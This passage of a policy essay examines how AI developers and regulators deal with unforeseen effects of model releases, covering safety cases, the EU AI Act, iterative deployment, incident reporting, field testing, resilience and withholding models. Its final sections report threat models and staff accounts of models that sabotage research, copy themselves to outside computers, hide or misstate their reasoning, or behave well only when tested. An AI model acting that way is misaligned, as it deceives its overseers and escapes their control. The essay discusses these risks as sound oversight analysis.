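Suppose a developer shows that each of ten threats has at most a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe, so their combined risk is at most 0.1%. If there is a 5% chance that the list omits a serious threat, and that threat would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, then $u$, the risk from outside the list, is 0.5%. This is most of the total risk, so better evidence about the ten listed threats would hardly reduce the total. These figures are invented, and estimating $u$ in practice is largely guesswork. Anthropic does, however, list ways its argument could fail. For example, abilities might change suddenly with scale, and models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

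A safety case also assumes that the setting stays roughly the same. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". A chatbot's context consists largely of what people decide to ask it, so it can change much faster than the context of a nuclear power station. A safety case that assumed ChatGPT would be used mostly for office work would soon have been out of date as personal use grew.

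OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability. It still wants structured safety documents before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Developers would then have to defend their assumptions much earlier than in a review just before launch.

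### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The EU AI Act puts its strictest rules on high-risk systems, such as software that decides which emergency patients to treat first. The company that supplies such a system (the provider) must state the system's "intended purpose", including the setting and conditions of use. It must then assess the risks of that use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Such misuse is use outside the stated purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

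This rule prevents the simplest form of the designer fallacy, since a provider can't dismiss a likely use by forbidding it. For example, the provider of a tool that advises nurses should expect some tired nurses to accept its advice without checking it. The provider needs to know how people behave around such tools, and much of this is already known. But regulators and courts will often decide what was "reasonably foreseeable" after something has gone wrong, when they can easily overestimate how obvious the danger was.

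The Act also covers some uses that the provider didn't foresee. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after sale and update the risk assessment with what they learn. If a hospital starts using a general chatbot to prioritise emergency patients, the hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. A person at home who asks the same chatbot about chest tightness takes on no such duties, because the Act exempts personal use. Millions of people can therefore start using a chatbot for medical advice without anyone taking on the responsibility that the hospital must.

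Wider effects mostly fall outside these rules, even when everyone foresees them. The provider's risk assessment covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users adequate information. If clinics respond to a good triage tool by closing their telephone lines, the provider can do very little about it in either way.

General-purpose models have no single intended purpose, so the Act treats them differently. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Training compute is a reasonable guide to a model's average ability, but not to how many people will use it or for what. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its number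 of users, which helps in estimating how large the model's effects will be but not what they will be.

### Releasing models in order to learn

Iterative deployment means releasing successive models early and often to learn from their use. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that introducing AI gradually gives people and institutions time to adapt, and gives developers a chance to correct mistakes. The developer doesn't need a full list of effects beforehand, but the approach works only if harms appear before they have done much damage, somebody notices them and connects them to the model, and the developer can undo them.

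The GPT-4o update came fairly close to meeting these conditions, since users soon noticed the flattery and OpenAI could restore the old version. OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 also supports iterative deployment, because the company corrected its expectations using records of misuse.

Slow harms are much harder to handle this way. If a harm takes $d$ months to become visible and the developer releases a model every $r$ months, about $d/r$ newer models will be in use by the time anyone sees it. If the harm takes a year and releases come every two months, there will be six newer models. OpenAI has released models at about this rate, with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 coming out in about seven months. The evidence can still be useful if the newer models share the harmful feature, but by then many more people will have used them.

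Some effects also remain after a rollback. OpenAI could have withdrawn ChatGPT a few months after its launch, but Google and others were already hurrying to release competitors.

Iterative deployment also works best when each model resembles the last, because the developer can then apply what it learns from one model to the next. A company that releases a model only every two years may see larger differences between models. This is a good reason to release often, provided that releasing less often would not slow the company's development of new models.

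### Monitoring, incident reports and field tests

OpenAI learns of possible safety incidents from automated monitoring, staff, user complaints, regulators and the press. Its response teams assess how serious an incident is, look for its cause and contain it. The company also decides whether the law requires a report. California requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger of death or serious injury. In the EU, providers of high-risk systems must generally report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner in some cases, such as a death.

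These rules suit sudden, visible failures, such as plane crashes. The harm is harder to see if a chatbot persuades a few people who are having heart attacks to stay at home. Suppose that 1,000 people in a country normally die of heart attacks each week, and that a chatbot adds ten deaths. If deaths occur independently, the normal weekly figure varies with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$, so ten more would go unnoticed. Over $n$ weeks, the extra deaths add up to $10n$ and the standard deviation grows to $32\sqrt{n}$. The extra deaths exceed two standard deviations only after about 40 weeks, by which time 400 people have died. Even this estimate assumes that the normal rate is known exactly and that nothing else changes, such as the weather or the treatment of heart disease.

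Legal definitions of AI incidents exclude some harms. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers things like stolen weights, loss of control and catastrophic harm, so it would almost certainly not have included the GPT-4o update, one of the best-documented surprises of any release. A reporting system that included such failures would receive far more reports, many of them trivial, but would also be more likely to reveal a pattern.

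Field testing could find some problems before release. Schwartz and colleagues propose that hundreds or thousands of people use a system under partly controlled conditions, in several sessions over days or weeks. Researchers would randomly assign people a version of the system, conceal which one they have, and record both what the system writes and what users do afterwards. Red teams could attack the system to find failures, and field tests could then measure how often those failures occur in ordinary use.

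This would fill much of the gap between replaying old conversations and giving a model to the public. The Oxford trial of medical chatbots did so on a small scale. But a field test of a few weeks can't detect a habit that takes a year to form, and people who volunteer for a study may be more careful than usual. Schwartz and colleagues also admit that results from thousands of participants don't automatically support conclusions about democracy or employment. They want new testing centres that bring together universities, companies and civil society, because no suitable infrastructure exists yet.

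### Strengthening society's defences

A government can also prepare for harmful effects without predicting which model will cause them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making society more resilient to unexpected developments. Their proposals include better incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, help for defenders who want to adopt AI, and support for institutions such as a free press.

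They argue that developers often can't prevent misuse by changing the model, because the model lacks the necessary context. A request for a persuasive email may come from a shop or a criminal, and the text could be the same. An email provider is in a better position to stop the criminal, since it can see where the message came from and how many people received it. Its filters also work whichever model wrote the message, including one whose weights anyone can download, while a company's release policy covers only its own models.

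The small effect of cheap fakes in the 2024 elections somewhat supports this argument. Resilience also helps with effects that AI doesn't cause, so money spent on it isn't wasted if a forecast proves wrong.

Governments that rely on resilience still need predictions. A government with a limited budget must choose between protecting hospitals' computers and monitoring for new diseases. Building resilience also takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to spread through the economy over decades, but in computer security, defenders had a head start of only about two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. They had that head start only because tests had found the hacking ability beforehand. Resilience also can't reverse deaths from an attack that the defences fail to stop.

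### Evaluation with and without goals

People who evaluate schools and social programmes have a similar disagreement about how to look for effects. The usual method is to measure how far a programme has achieved its stated goals. In 1972, the philosopher Michael Scriven proposed "goal-free evaluation", in which evaluators avoid learning the goals. They look for all the programme's effects and judge them by the needs of the people affected. Scriven thought that knowing the goals gave evaluators tunnel vision, and that calling an effect a "side effect" made it sound unimportant.

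Suppose a hospital adopts the symptom chatbot to shorten its waiting times. An evaluator who knows this goal will measure waiting times. A goal-free evaluator, who hasn't been told it, might spend a month with patients, receptionists and nurses, and discover that older people have stopped calling because they think the telephone line has closed. OpenAI's audit for new kinds of misbehaviour is a little like this, but it examines only a model's replies. No major developer's published framework calls for outsiders to study a release's effects without first seeing the company's list of expected effects, although this would be a fairly cheap way to find what the list missed.

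Goal-free evaluation has its own problems. The evaluator has to decide whose needs count, may miss a subtle effect that someone with a hypothesis would have tested for, and can start only once people are using the system. It also can't replace tests against fixed standards, such as those that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

Michael Patton, another evaluation theorist, developed "developmental evaluation" for programmes that never settle into a final form. The evaluator works alongside the team, watches how the work develops and helps the team adapt as it goes. This suits AI products, which may change several times before a conventional two-year study is finished. But the evaluator loses some independence, and a team without fixed standards can describe any failure as a lesson. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed having evaluators inside AI companies who have "employee-like access"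 but assess safety independently (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This might keep some of the advantages of developmental evaluation.

### How developers mix the two views

The table sets out what each practice assumes, with some of the evidence on each side.

| Practice | Main assumption | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
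| Capability thresholds | Tests reveal a dangerous ability before it does harm | Anthropic found Mythos Preview's hacking ability before any public release | METR thought it plausible that models had crossed a threshold unrecognised |
| Safety cases | The developer has considered the main threats, and the setting is stable | Long use in aviation and nuclear power | ChatGPT's mix of uses changed greatly in a year |
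| Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse | Providers can anticipate how people will use a system | OpenAI warned of emotional attachment in 2024 | OpenAI's 2019 list of uses for language models omitted programming |
| Iterative deployment | Harms appear early and developers can undo them | OpenAI corrected the GPT-4o update within days | Users had built routines and attachments around GPT-4o |
| Monitoring and incident reports | Somebody can connect a harm to the system | GPT-3's records revealed unexpected kinds of misuse | Companies seldom see what happens after a conversation |
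| Field testing | Effects appear within weeks, and volunteers behave like other users | The Oxford trial found failures that simulated patients missed | Many programmers refused to do without AI for METR's second trial |
| Resilience | Defences work against many threats and are ready in time | Most election fakes in 2024 had little effect | Defenders needed a delay to prepare for Mythos |

No major developer relies on only one view. OpenAI has detailed tiers for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, but calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory". Anthropic sets thresholds, but publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each release. In these reports, it must reconsider earlier decisions about internal use in light of new information. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Microsoft's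 *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, as well as more resilience and better plans for when safeguards fail.

Companies mostly apply the planning view to catastrophes and the open-ended view to everyday harms. They plan for catastrophes because learning about them by trial and error would be too dangerous. Records of use give developers plenty of evidence about ordinary mistakes, but there has never been an AI catastrophe from which they could estimate a rate, so a threshold that a company has never seen a model cross is mostly an educated guess. This approach is sensible, but it means that companies use their most confident-looking procedures where they have the least evidence.

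### The dispute over withholding models

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, explains why a model that seems too dangerous to release may not be safe to keep inside the company either. Testing just before release makes sense for toys and cars, whose dangers mostly begin when customers get them, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public earlier. Someone may steal its weights, staff may misuse it, or the model may sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers while pursuing goals that nobody intended.

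METR also points out that training is less reversible than use. A company can take a model offline, but as long as it keeps the weights, somebody may steal them. METR therefore recommends that companies test for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before wide internal use, and avoid developing models their safeguards can't handle. It also recommends better security and more disclosure. It still considers tests before release necessary, but not sufficient.

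Later events, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, have made this argument more persuasive. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* warned that progress had outpaced several risk management practices, especially because risks now emerge during development. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, likewise argues that safeguards must cover risky uses out of public view.

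In November 2026, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates said that the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it. Some staff thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted to stop training new models. The sources were anonymous, and the report doesn't show how many of their colleagues disagree, but such specific complaints from people close to the work deserve serious attention.

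One proposal is to keep the most capable models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit through narrower products. This would prevent much misuse, and the public could still gain from some of the work. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone can read a proof. But many benefits depend on people using a model for their own purposes, including ones the company may never have thought of, such as solving historical ciphers.

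Keeping models internal would also leave a few companies with abilities that nobody else has. METR doubts that society wants a small number of people to decide in secret how to use very powerful AI. It adds that people need to know what AI can do in order to protect themselves. If they know that a model can produce convincing photographs, they can be suspicious of photographs. Disclosure and access for government testers and independent researchers could each reduce some of these problems without a full release. But a few selected testers won't discover everything that millions of users would.

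An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". At the end of November, Ortutay reported that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead described the decision as a pause in general release, which alone would leave the internal risks in place. In its statement to Mills, Anthropic mentioned a delay to pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, which supports Ortutay's account.

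*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. This addresses the internal risk directly, but while two weeks may be enough to find obvious faults, it is probably not enough to catch a model that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's policy also gives it 30 days to publish an analysis after it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The model could therefore be helping to build its successor before anyone outside the company reads about those risks.

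Delays also have drawbacks. Amodei argues that stopping AI development altogether would be neither feasible nor desirable, because of AI's benefits and because authoritarian states might build it first. But a short delay may cost companies less than they fear. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news, although one day's trading is weak evidence of what a longer delay would cost.

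The case for withholding a model from the public is much weaker when the danger comes from the model itself than when it comes from users. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to trick them. Such a model may be more dangerous inside the company, where it can work on its successor's code and data, than in a public chat product. Staff who fear this have a better argument for restricting internal use, or for not training the model yet, than for only keeping it from the public.
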